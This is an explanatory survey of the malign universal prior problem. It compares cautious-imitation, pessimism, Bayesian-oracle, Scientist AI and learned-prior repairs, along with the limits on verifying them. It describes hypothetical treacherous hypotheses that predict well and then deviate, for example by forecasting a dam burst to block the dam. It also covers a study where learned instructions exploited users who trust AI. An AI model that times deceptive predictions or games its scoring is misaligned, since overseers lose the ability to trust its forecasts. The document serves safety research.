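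Physicalism is the most direct fix for the coincidence that manipulators exploit, but it is also one of the least developed. It doesn't depend on keeping the predictor ignorant or slow, so it might still work as predictors improve. But nobody can use it yet, because it lacks a defined prior, a learning bound and an estimate of the computing power required. Even in theory, manipulators may keep some weight, and Kosoy and Appel would rely on a further safeguard that acts only when the leading hypotheses agree.

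## Acting cautiously on a prior that may be malign

Users can also keep a suspect prior and act on it only when every hypothesis with enough weight agrees. If the honest hypothesis has enough weight to be consulted, manipulators then gain little from outweighing it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda turned this idea into an algorithm and proved several theorems about it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021).

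### Imitating a person who can be asked

Their imitator learns to act as a human demonstrator would, in a world that never resets, where one mistake may be permanent. Each hypothesis is a policy that gives the probability of every action the demonstrator might take after any history. At each step the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight, which it updates only on actions that the demonstrator chose.
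2. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The designer sets α, which is a small number.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it.
4. These probabilities add up to at most one. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one kept hypothesis gives "left" 70% and "right" 30%, and another gives each 50%. The imitator goes left with probability 50%, goes right with probability 30%, and asks for help with probability 20%.

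If the imitator keeps the honest hypothesis, it never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, however many manipulators it also keeps and whatever their weight. In the bit-counting example, the honest hypothesis predicts a 0 at the decisive moment and the manipulators predict a 1. The lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives to each bit is therefore zero, so the imitator is certain to ask, and the answer rules out the manipulators before anyone acts on their prediction.

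Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits, and α was 10^(−14). For one possible recommendation, the kept hypotheses gave probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used the lowest, 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

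### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list with some starting weight w. The imitator then keeps the true policy at every step with a probability of at least

1 − α/w.

A true hypothesis loses weight only through bad luck, and the chance that its posterior ever falls to a hundredth of its starting weight w is at most 1%. Setting α to w/100 therefore gives at least a 99% chance that its posterior always stays above α.

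A second theorem limits requests for help. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12).

Because this sum is finite, requests must become rarer, but they may never stop. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and keep asking forever.

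The same arithmetic applies if the data in the running example are a person's choices. The honest hypothesis is behind by 2^20 to 1, so its current weight is about one in a million, and α must be below that for the imitator to keep it. If we treat the current posterior as the starting weight and want the 99% guarantee, α has to be about 10^(−8). With two possible actions, the limit is

2 × (1.05 × 10^8)³ × 2.5 × 10^7 ≈ 6 × 10^31.

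An imitator could ask for help every second for about 2 × 10^24 years without exceeding this limit. Because α has to shrink along with w, each further bit of the manipulators' lead multiplies the limit by 16. If they led by 350 bits, the limit would be about 10^429 requests.

The bound is probably very loose. For the travel agent, assuming that all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the formula allows about 2 × 10^50 requests, while the imitator made only 487. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether a better proof would improve it.

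By another of their theorems, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. This theorem has the same weakness. With the numbers above, even over a single step, its guarantee is useful only if the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below one in a number with about 17 billion digits.

Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator choose every action at first, so that the true policy has a large weight before the imitator takes over. This works well against hypotheses that predict badly, but manipulative hypotheses predict perfectly until the decisive moment. In the running example, the early data would therefore raise the honest hypothesis's weight from 2^(−1,500) to 2^(−20) and no further.

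### How often it would have to ask

Christiano described a bad case in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's announcement of the result. It has N hypotheses, one of them honest, and N dangerous decisions. At each decision, either all the dishonest hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction or all but one of them predict correctly. Nobody knows in advance which decision is catastrophic, so the imitator has to ask every time. The number of requests can therefore grow in proportion to 1/w, whereas the universal prior's error bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

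Kosoy replied with a simpler rule that comes close to this minimum. It assumes that every hypothesis deterministically predicts 0 or 1, and that the designer knows the honest hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and all manipulators together have at most ε. The designer discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. The predictor outputs 0 if all the remaining hypotheses predict 0, or if those that predict 0 outweigh those that predict 1 by more than ε. It applies the same test to 1, and asks for help if neither output passes.

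At first each request removes about half of the surviving weight. Later each one still removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, so the total number of requests is roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

In the running example, ε is 2^(−1,480) and δ is 2^(−1,500), which gives about 1,480 requests plus about a million. Someone who answered one a minute for eight hours a day would finish in six years. The total is far below 6 × 10^31, but with a lead of 350 bits it would be about 10^105. Christiano accepted the result for deterministic people and expected the second term to become (ε/δ)² for people whose choices involve chance, which is about a trillion for a 20-bit lead.

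These are worst cases, in which the manipulators deviate at a million different moments. Cohen pointed out that a single manipulator with a million times the honest hypothesis's weight leads to only one request, because one answer refutes it. Christiano answered that if a treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there are about 2^100 treacherous programs shorter than the honest one, because bits can be added to the first treacherous program to make others. If the added bits do nothing, all these variants deviate together and one answer rules them out. The number of requests grows only if the variants deviate at different moments.

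Cohen doubts that the manipulators would spread out their deviations. As a group they would benefit from exhausting the demonstrator's patience, but any one that deviates early is refuted and gains nothing. Many of them are also likely to choose the same moments, the most valuable ones. Christiano replied that if users will answer only a billion requests and there are a billion competent manipulators, the users should expect to lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity is worth.

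Cohen answered that the imitator doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous, because a deviation triggers a request to the demonstrator. This holds as long as the demonstrator keeps answering. If the users lose patience and raise α, the remaining manipulators can deviate without triggering a request, so a manipulator has a reason to wait.

### When the lead is too large

Kosoy had used a similar method, which she calls confidence thresholds, in earlier work on agents that delegate to an adviser. In the discussion of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she explains why she doesn't expect the method to be enough for a Cartesian predictor. A predictor that stops whenever any hypothesis disagrees will always stop. If it instead ignores hypotheses that are less likely than the leading one by more than some margin, the manipulators will win, because they may be "astronomically" more likely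 than the honest hypothesis. Christiano put the practical limit on this margin at about 30 bits, a factor of a billion.

Cohen's main reply was that he expected the honest hypothesis to rank above treacherous ones, as in his earlier estimates, because a treacherous program must do the honest one's work and also decide when to deviate. Christiano objected that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. The shortest description of a person might be "run program X, then run whatever X prints", and the program that X prints could be much longer than X. Cohen granted that he might be wrong, and said that possibility was why he worked on the problem.

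Kosoy's own answer is to reduce the lead first. Physicalism is one way to do it. In the thread under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, she sketched another, a prior that chooses a world and a reading rule separately:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior.
2. Draw a number n from a distribution that often gives large values.
3. Build a random finite automaton, a simple machine with n internal states, and use it to read the program's output.

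A complicated reading rule then adds few bits to a hypothesis, because every hypothesis gets a large machine to read its data with, so manipulators would save few bits by making their output easy to find. Christiano worried that a "giant" universe could run every possible computation and leave the reading machine to pick out the useful one. Kosoy replied that a random machine is far less likely to pick out a particular program than the universal prior is to produce that program directly. Christiano still feared that an attacker would exploit any gap left in such a design, including the anthropic update, and Kosoy has not proved a theorem about the design.

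A threshold makes these other repairs easier, because they only have to bring the honest hypothesis within a few dozen bits of the most probable one, rather than make it the most probable.

### Forecasts, plans and vetoes

An imitator can ask the person it imitates, but a predictor of future events often has nobody to ask. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for ordinary prediction, in which the predictor gives each outcome the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it and leaves the rest unassigned. The sum of the squared unassigned probabilities is again finite. But at the decisive moment in the running example, this predictor would give both 0 and 1 a minimum probability of zero, leaving all the probability unassigned. Users who have to decide before the outcome is known would get no forecast when they most need one.

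The rule of trusting the lowest figure comes from an earlier design, the pessimistic agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). This agent makes its own plans to earn reward and can hand control to a human mentor. It keeps its leading models of the world, scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of them, and prefers the plan with the highest score.

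Its safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event with a simple enough description, some model matches the true world until the event first occurs and predicts zero reward from then on. Until the event happens, no evidence counts against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it and avoids the event. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, a similar threat stops an agent from learning.

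Manipulators can make threats too. Suppose the honest model gives plan A a reward of 0.9 and plan B a reward of 0.01, while the manipulators' model gives A zero and B 0.5. The agent compares the plans by their lowest scores, which are 0 for A and 0.01 for B, so it picks B unless it hands control to its mentor. It does this although B is terrible under the honest model. An imitator that kept the honest hypothesis would choose B by itself no more often than the demonstrator would.

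In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors use the hypotheses only to assess actions that another system proposes. The oracle estimates how likely each action is to cause a harm that the designers have defined. If α is below δ × P*, where P* is the prior weight of the true theory, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the oracle always keeps the true theory. The real chance of harm is then no higher than the highest estimate from the theories it keeps, and the designers can veto the action if that estimate is too high.

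The paper also proves a weaker bound that doesn't need a kept set. This bound is the largest product of a theory's posterior and the probability of harm under that theory, divided by δ × P*. In the running example, with δ at 1%, the division multiplies that product by about 10^8. If manipulators hold nearly all the posterior, the bound falls under 1% only if they put the chance of harm below one in ten billion.

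Both bounds assume that the true theory is on the list and that someone can estimate its weight. If both assumptions hold, manipulators can't hide a harm that the true theory predicts. They can still block a safe action by predicting disaster, which matters a good deal if doing nothing is also dangerous. None of these methods deals with manipulators who act through a computation's physical side effects instead of its output. Kosoy pointed out this gap in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and Cohen agreed.

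### The Scientist AI programme

Bengio and his co-authors have built a larger proposal around the same kind of oracle. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world without goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give the most detailed safety argument so far in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Several of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation that Bengio founded.

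The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed dataset. The dataset separates facts from claims, so it would record "this website said in 2025 that the Earth is flat", and the Predictor would estimate the probability that the Earth is flat. Training rewards the Predictor for matching the posterior, never for what happens after people use its answers. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

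The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose answers would lead to serious harm even with the guardrail in place. Group all possible Predictors by how well they score in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply such a share. Then

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

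For illustration, if one Predictor in a trillion were dangerous (R) and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand (C), the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a hidden aim needs many coordinated errors, or a few very large ones, and that C is small because training never rewards the results of those errors. The theorem is simple, so the conclusion that the chance is small depends almost entirely on these two arguments. The paper sets requirements for such a system but doesn't give a complete method for building one.

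The result addresses hidden aims that arise in the Predictor during training, but it offers much less protection against a malign prior because it measures danger by the posterior that the Predictor is trying to match. If manipulators control nearly all of that posterior, a Predictor that copies them counts as accurate. Both the guardrail and the theorem's definition of "dangerous" would then rely on the manipulators' estimate of the harm.

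Bengio and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the prior is neutral and that the posterior recognises the relevant harms. They explicitly exclude priors engineered to cause harm. Their example of a neutral prior favours short descriptions of causal models, the kind of preference Christiano's argument relies on. They expect mechanisms that could carry out a complicated harmful plan to have little weight in such a prior, because most mechanisms don't contain that much coordination. But in Christiano's argument a short program is enough to produce the planners, so the theorem doesn't establish how much weight manipulators have.

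*AI Safety* (September 2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system. For example, an AI agent might propose a software patch, the Predictor would estimate its consequences, and partly independent controls would check the result. These controls could catch a bad forecast if they didn't rely on the same prior.

### When no kept hypothesis is honest

If the threshold α is too high, the imitator can fail without warning. One commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* imagined ten billion policies with equal weight and α set to 1 in 10,000. The imitator keeps only 10,000 policies, so the honest one has about a one-in-a-million chance of being included. All the others behave well until the demonstrator is distracted, then select actions that kill the demonstrator. Because the kept policies select the same actions, the imitator doesn't ask the demonstrator what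 to do. Later requests get no reply because the demonstrator is dead, and the imitator learns to imitate this by doing nothing.

Cohen's remedy is a smaller α. With α below one in ten billion, the imitator would keep every policy and ask before the attack. But it would also have to run every policy it keeps, and there can be as many as 1/α of them, which is already about a hundred million for the larger α in the running example.

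This is harder with real AI systems because training a neural network usually produces one model, not a ranked list of hypotheses. Developers could train several networks and act only when they agree, but other commenters expected networks trained in the same way to make the same mistakes. Cohen claims a solution only for an idealised Bayesian reasoner.

| Method | What it assumes about the prior | Help it needs | If the honest hypothesis is missing or has too little weight |
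|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | The true policy's weight is well above α | A demonstrator who answers in time | It can follow manipulators without asking |
| Kosoy's rule | Known limits on the weights of the honest hypothesis and the manipulators | A person who answers in time | It can output the manipulators' answer without asking |
| Pessimistic agent | The leading models include the true one and ones that punish new events | A mentor who can take over | It can choose a disastrous plan that every kept model likes |
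| Harm bound | The true theory's weight is above α/δ | A definition of harm and a safe alternative to a vetoed action | It can approve a harmful action |
| Scientist AI Predictor | The prior is neutral and the posterior recognises the relevant harms | A safe fallback when the guardrail withholds an answer | The guardrail can rely on the manipulators' estimates |

For the first four methods, the designer needs at least a rough lower limit on the honest hypothesis's weight. Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on estimating it, because it depends entirely on the prior. Too low an estimate leads to extra requests and vetoes, but if the estimate is too high, the designer may see no sign of the mistake until the decisive moment.

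## Having people judge the hypotheses

All of these cautious methods work better when the honest hypothesis starts with a reasonable weight. In 2020 Christiano favoured giving it that weight directly, by replacing the machine's prior with people's judgement. His *Learning the prior* (2020) describes how people could decide which hypotheses are plausible while a machine does the searching.

### Why a neural network has the wrong prior

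A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them until the outputs match the data, and usually a huge number of settings match equally well. Which one training finds depends on the method, which may favour small parameters or settings that are easy to reach in small steps. This preference acts as a prior, although nobody chose it as a description of the world. Christiano points out that it is far from what a careful person would believe after studying the same data.

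One result is that networks need more data than they should. If that were the only problem, it might not matter for safety, because helpful and harmful AI systems would both need the extra data. Christiano gives two reasons to expect worse problems.

One problem is that people can't check the answers to some questions. A network could report what it has worked out, or whatever would look best to the people assessing it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) explains that Christiano suspects reporting what looks best is the simpler policy, since it depends only on things people can verify. Other AI systems could still use the unreported knowledge to gain influence for themselves.

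His other reason is the malign prior argument, which he applies to any broad prior containing programs that reason well. Before seeing any data, such a reasoner can infer that it exists and that its choices matter, which rules out most programs. Suppose specifying the reasoner takes 200 bits, but its own prior favours the true world by 300 bits more than the outer prior does. The reasoner then starts 100 bits ahead of the honest hypothesis. If the outer prior already gave the true world those 300 bits, the reasoner would start 200 bits behind. Christiano therefore wants the outer prior to be at least as good as any prior that a program inside it could use.

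### How the procedure works

Suppose a person has a set of old questions with known answers and a set of new questions about the coming years. If both sets are small, the person can study the old questions and answer the new ones. If there are too many new questions, the person can answer a random sample and a network can learn to imitate those answers. The person still does the harder part, applying lessons from the old questions to new circumstances, so the network only has to answer questions like the ones it trained on.

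Nobody can study billions of old questions, so Christiano adds a text, Z, containing the background beliefs that a person would need. It might include rules for extending trends and estimates of important quantities. If x is a question and y is its answer, the procedure is as follows:

1. People judge how plausible different texts are, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People read a text Z and a question x, then judge how likely each answer is if Z is true. Another model, f, learns to predict these judgements.
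3. A search looks for the Z with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum covers all the old questions.
4. People use the winning text to answer a random sample of the new questions.
5. A final model learns to imitate their answers and handles the rest.

The score in step 3 is Bayes' theorem in logarithms. The winning text is the one people would consider most probable if they could update on all the data, although each person considers only one question at a time. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, gives a simplified account based on her work with Christiano at OpenAI. She suggests asking people which of two texts is more plausible, since few could assign a sensible probability to either.

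Christiano wants Z to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how many people each patient infects. But *Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that the procedure, as written, still seems to pick a single best text. The universal prior's error bound comes from averaging over all hypotheses, so it doesn't directly apply to picking just one.

### Huskies on snow and grass

Barnes gives the example of a system that learns to recognise dog breeds. Every husky in the training photos is standing on snow, but some in the new photos are on grass. A rule that identifies huskies as large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves fits the training photos just as well as a rule that identifies them by many white pixels in the lower half of the photo.

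The numbers below are illustrative. They assume 1,000 training photos, and that each rule gives every correct label a probability of 99%.

| | Wolf-like dog | White pixels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loss on the training photos (bits) | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Penalty under the network's prior (bits) | 40 | 30 |
| Total for the network (bits) | 54.5 | 44.5 |
| Penalty under the human prior (bits) | 20 | 40 |
| Total for people (bits) | 34.5 | 54.5 |
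| Chance it gives "husky" for a husky on grass | 99% | 1% |

The network's prior favours the white-pixel rule by ten bits, or about a thousand to one. If we average the two rules using those odds, we give a husky on grass only a 1.1% chance of being a husky. People favour the wolf-like rule by 20 bits, so the search picks the text stating that rule, and anyone who reads it will label the dog correctly.

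Human judgement changes the answer here only because both rules fit the data equally well. A single training photo of a husky on grass would count against the white-pixel rule by about 6.6 bits relative to the other rule, and two would reverse the network's preference without human judgement. Manipulators are a harder case because they deliberately match all the past data.

In the earlier worked example, manipulators led by 20 bits under the universal prior. If people judge the honest hypothesis to be a billion times more plausible, it leads by 30 bits instead. The main attraction of this method is that people's odds replace those of the universal prior, so the honest hypothesis would still lead by 30 bits even if the universal prior had put manipulators 350 bits ahead. However, the simulation argument might convince the judges too, and then manipulators would get whatever weight the judges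 thought they deserved.

In a reply under his post, Christiano compares the human judge to the programming language of a universal prior, and Z to a program written in it. The comparison shows how manipulators could return, much as they do through interpreters on any universal machine. A text could tell its readers to run a certain program and trust the output. The judges would have to notice such texts and penalize them heavily.

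### A text too long to read

A few pages can't hold everything a network learns from billions of examples. Christiano suggests that Z could be a whole library, which people would consult with the help of AI systems. In one method, called amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to AI assistants. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and quote short passages from Z, and a person decides which answer is right. Nobody would have to write out the whole library, since a model could produce each passage on request.

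Christiano later became less hopeful about this. In the comments he says that Z will probably have to closely resemble the network's own parameters for the method to compete with ordinary training. He admits that this may only restate the original problem, because people would still have to work out what those parameters imply about new cases.

Barnes considers a version in which Z is a neural network with notes attached, where a note might label neuron 327 as a dog-ear detector. People can then leave low-level vision to the network, so Z would need much less text. She imagines a blind person labelling the photos. With a purely written Z, this person would have to calculate the edges of objects pixel by pixel. Labelled detectors for ears, tails and fur would make the task manageable.

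The notes could be wrong, since a search could label the snow detector "husky detector" without doing worse on the training photos. Barnes hopes the human prior would catch this, because a person could see that the supposed husky detector responds to snow and ignores ears and fur. That works if people can follow the path from one detector to the next. Nobody knows whether they could do so for a network that predicts how proteins fold, where people lack trained intuition.

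Searching is also difficult, because text doesn't change smoothly and a computer can't improve it by the small adjustments that train a network. Christiano suggests having people propose texts and revisions, training a model to imitate how they explore, and searching among that model's proposals. In 2020 he was fairly optimistic about such engineering problems, but said his post was nowhere near a convincing argument that the approach would work.

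### Texts that persuade

A search for the highest-scoring text will find texts that people overrate. Suppose one false text in a million seems 30 bits more plausible than it should. A search through a billion texts would find about a thousand of these, and any that fit the data could beat the honest text. The judges' accuracy on ordinary texts is little evidence against this problem, since the search picks out their rare mistakes.

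In the comments under *Learning the prior*, Charlie Steiner worried that Z might contain strange patterns that teach f about the data but mean nothing to a reader. Christiano answered that f gains nothing by learning such facts, because it only has to predict what a person would say after reading Z. This answers the worry about hidden codes well if f imitates people accurately on odd texts as well as normal ones, but it doesn't address texts that mislead people. Debate might help with those if an opponent can point out the flaw in terms the judge understands.

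Another commenter asked how anyone could learn a safe prior starting from a malign one. The models that imitate the judges and run the search are neural networks, so they have the implicit prior that Christiano wants to replace. Manipulators who can influence these models have a strong incentive to hide a later betrayal in the learned prior. Nobody in the thread replied to the question.

Even the last step, which only imitates people on ordinary questions, doesn't rule out rare catastrophic answers. Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a model that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of a catastrophic answer each time. If N is 1,000, the model has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only that answers are good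 on average. He thinks developers need a separate defence against rare failures, but that without a good prior they couldn't tell which answers were failures.

### Judging a whole text at once

A person can use Z on a photo of a dog by reading only the passages about similar dogs, but judging how plausible Z is requires assessing all of it together. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thinks this is a serious obstacle. In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), which also includes comments by Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, he starts with several near-identical sentences about huskies and one about tomatoes.

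Suppose each sentence has a 90% chance of being true. The husky sentences are true or false together, so the chance that all of them are true is still about 90%. Adding the tomato sentence lowers it to about 81%, because tomatoes have nothing to do with huskies. If Z contains a thousand versions of the husky sentence, treating them as one claim gives a penalty of 0.15 bits, while treating them as independent gives a penalty of 152 bits, and an error that large could determine the result of the search.

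People can't easily avoid this problem by sorting the sentences into unrelated groups. A model that generates sentences can usually move from one to another in tiny steps, so a long chain of sentences, each closely related to the next, may connect a sentence about huskies to one about tomatoes. Irving also doubts that people give reliable probabilities even for single statements. Someone who wanted to mislead them could make a good text seem absurdly unlikely by choosing statements that look independent but aren't.

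He hopes that the plausibility of the whole text might follow from the probabilities of small groups of statements, say two or three. Taken literally, this is false, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die. Any two of the claims "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" are both true with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the last claim is instead "2 or 3", every pair still has probability 1/4, but the three can never all be true.

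Shah replied that ordinary debate should be able to handle this. If one debater says that Z has a probability of 10^(−30) and the other says 10^(−24), they can split the text in half, find the half they disagree about, and repeat until they reach a single sentence. Irving objected that the probability of that sentence depends on the rest of the text, and that neither of them could say what a debate about it would look like. Irving's objection seems right, because splitting the text shortens the disputed passage but doesn't reduce the evidence that bears on it.

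Hubinger suggested letting debaters point out what their opponent would have said in a different debate. This would expose contradictions like the one in Irving's example, taken from the economist Tyler Cowen, of a system that assumes supply responds strongly to prices when it defends government stimulus, but weakly when it defends a higher minimum wage. Hubinger concedes that his rule would miss a contradiction spread over too many statements to show to a person.

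Irving thinks an approximate version of his assumption could be enough if designers allow a margin for error. Engineers can prove that the error in some computer calculations stays below a known limit for every possible input, so no adversary can find an exception. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for human judgements of a long text.

### The nearest experiment

No direct test of imitative generalisation seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues, updated in June 2026. A commenter wrote that month that it was very similar to imitative generalisation, and that they knew of no empirical work on imitative generalisation itself.

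Biddulph and colleagues improve a language model by rewriting its instructions, not its parameters. A second language model repeatedly reads the first one's attempts and their scores, then proposes better instructions. Whatever the system learns should therefore appear in readable text. They tested this on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, the model scored well by endorsing users' delusions, but only if those users tended to trust AI advice without checking it. The optimised instructions stated this rule explicitly, whereas models trained in the usual way very rarely mentioned it in their reasoning. When Biddulph and colleagues had a language model delete the objectionable parts of the instructions, cheating fell and performance on the real goal improved.

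Their search selects text only by its score, not by how plausible people find it, so it tests whether learned text is readable but doesn't test the human prior. The results also support some of the doubts about Z. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions scored as well as ordinary training. Some harmless-looking phrases still caused cheating after the deletions. For instance, telling the model that it was a "logic engine" working with a grading script made it copy answers from a fake script more often. If a model already cheats without instructions, the learned text may never mention the cheating.

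### How far it meets the criteria

The method would be reliable only if people gave the honest hypothesis a fair weight, Z could express it, and the search found it. Even if all three conditions hold, no theorem shows that a predictor built this way comes close to the honest hypothesis. The method could leave manipulators with almost no weight at decisive moments without anyone measuring their lead under the universal prior. But the judges would have to resist persuasive texts, and the models would have to imitate the judges faithfully. Shah pointed out that a system with an incentive to generalise as people do may still have other aims and be waiting to act on them.

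With more computing power, the search would find more of the judges' mistakes. Christiano hopes that amplification and debate would improve the judges at the same rate, but this is unproven. The method can be used today for narrow questions that need only a few pages of background, all of which people can read. For a general predictor, it is still a research proposal, and Barnes said in a 2021 interview that she and her colleagues had no version in mind that seemed likely to work.

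## Verifying that a prior is non-malign

Before anyone relies on a prior repaired in one of these ways for an important decision, they will want evidence that manipulators hold no material weight in it. A long record of accurate predictions provides little of this evidence.

### Why accuracy is not enough

A test of a prior is informative only if a malign prior would probably produce different results from a safe one. In the earlier worked example, the manipulators predicted every past observation as well as the honest hypothesis did, and they led by 20 bits. The results are the same until the decisive moment, so a designer learns no more about manipulators from a trillion correct predictions than from a thousand.

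Manipulators can cause harm without using up their lead. Suppose that at the decisive moment, the honest hypothesis gives the correct next bit a probability of 1 and the manipulators give it 1/1,024. The manipulators lose 10 bits but still lead by 10, or about a thousand to one. Users see an event that the predictor gave a 0.1% chance, which sometimes happens to good forecasters too. The error bound allows this because it limits the total loss but not its timing, and 10 bits is less than 1% of the 1,500-bit limit.

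In principle, the same bound could certify the next prediction. If the honest hypothesis predicts with certainty, the predictor's total loss cannot exceed K, so its loss on all future predictions is at most K minus its loss so far. In the example, the predictor has lost about 1,480 bits on past data. The remaining 20 bits equal the manipulators' lead. If only 0.01 bits remained, the predictor would have to give the true next bit a probability of at least 99.3%.

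Users can add up the losses so far, but they don't know K, and a rough upper limit isn't enough. If they could show only that K is at most 1,600, they would have to allow for 120 bits of future loss. Anyone who had found the honest hypothesis and measured its length could use it instead of the predictor.

### The exchange about hidden optimisers

In 2025, two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* disagreed about whether error bounds rule out hidden optimisers, programs that predict well in order to pursue their own goals. One favoured the cut-off version of Solomonoff induction, which limits program length and running time. The other asked how anyone could know that the surviving programs had no goals and wouldn't make forecasts that influence the events they forecast. The first commenter cited the error bound in reply.

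The critic replied that such bounds are asymptotic or average-case, and so useless for this purpose, because a program with goals can wait as long as it likes before making a false prediction that serves them. The critic offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bounds rule out hidden optimisers. The defender answered that the bound covers the total expected error over all data points, however many there are. The critic, who already knew a very similar bound, responded that hidden optimisers also predict very well on average, which puts them "well below the bound", and can time their errors carefully.

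The bound has the form the defender described, but the critic's conclusion from it is correct, because a hidden optimiser may need only one serious error. The defender also acknowledged that the bound assumes programs can only output bits. On a real computer, a program might try to exploit the hardware that runs it.

The critic also mentioned in passing that a program can make false predictions about choices that nobody is likely to make. Suppose a town asks a predictor what will happen if it builds a dam and if it doesn't. Manipulators who don't want the dam predict that it will burst. The town doesn't build it, so nobody finds out that the forecast was false, and the manipulators lose no bits. They can do this at every decision. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior works in the same way. Even a predictor with 0.01 bits of loss remaining could mislead its users like this.

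### Inspecting programs

The designer could instead read the programs that make the predictions. Rice's theorem (1953) limits what this can achieve. It states that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever print "the dam will burst". For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and prints those words if P finishes. A checker that worked on every program would therefore let us decide whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

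Rice's theorem doesn't directly rule out a checker for manipulators, because it covers only what programs compute, and two programs can print the same bits although only one of them simulates a civilisation. But a general checker for simulated civilisations is still impossible. For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P and starts simulating a civilisation if P finishes, so the checker would have to decide whether P halts, which no algorithm can do for every program. The designer would also need a precise definition of a manipulator, which nobody has.

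A checker can still be useful if it sometimes gives no verdict. The designer can keep only the hypotheses that pass, though this will exclude some harmless ones, possibly including the honest hypothesis.

Restricted classes of programs are easier to check. If every program must stop within a fixed number of steps, a checker can run each one and see what it prints. For a finite automaton with 20 internal states, the checker can trace every state the automaton could reach. But a check that is possible in principle can still take far too long. If a program's forecast depends on 100 earlier bits, there are about 10^30 possible inputs. At a billion inputs a second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years.

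Even a complete list of a program's forecasts wouldn't show which ones were false. A checker could discover that a program predicts that a dam will burst, but the users need the predictor because they don't know whether the dam will burst.

Random sampling can't rule out dangerous manipulators either. Suppose a designer draws a million programs from the universal prior, inspects each one perfectly and finds no manipulators. This gives 95% confidence that manipulators make up less than about three millionths of the prior, or 2^(−18). In the worked example they make up only 2^(−1,480), but they are still dangerous because the honest hypothesis has even less weight. No feasible sample would include the manipulators or the honest hypothesis.

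The designer might instead try to prove that every manipulative program is long. This requires ruling out every shorter program, which is much harder than proving that a short manipulative program exists, because someone can do that by writing one and showing what it does. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any fixed, reliable set of axioms has a limit on how long a description it can prove a particular string needs. Otherwise, a program of a few thousand bits could search through all the proofs for a string proven to need a million bits, and print it. That short program would be a description of the string, which contradicts the proof.

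Someone might therefore prove one day that a particular universal prior is malign by producing a short enough program, but measuring description lengths provides no general method for proving that a universal prior is safe.

### What proofs can certify

A designer can still prove that a repair works under certain assumptions, but for most repairs those assumptions are harder to check than the proof.

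| Repair | What a proof can certify | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A different universal machine | Total excess loss is at most K bits on that machine | The true world is computable |
| A short list of n equally weighted models | Total loss is within log₂ n bits of the best model's | One of the models is good, and someone has correctly checked that none contains manipulators |
| A penalty or limit on running time | Predictions are nearly as good as those of the best fast program | Some fast program predicts our world well |
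| A penalty on memory | The agent probably uses only benign models from some episode onwards, if the penalty is severe enough | Every accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one |
| Physicalist hypotheses | A hypothesis implies a minimum probability that the world runs a given program | The hypothesis is correct, since no theorem yet covers learning |
| Acting only when hypotheses agree | The true policy stays among those consulted with a probability of at least 1 − α/w | The true policy's starting weight is at least w |
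| Human judgement of hypotheses | Nothing yet | People weigh the hypotheses fairly, and models imitate those people accurately |
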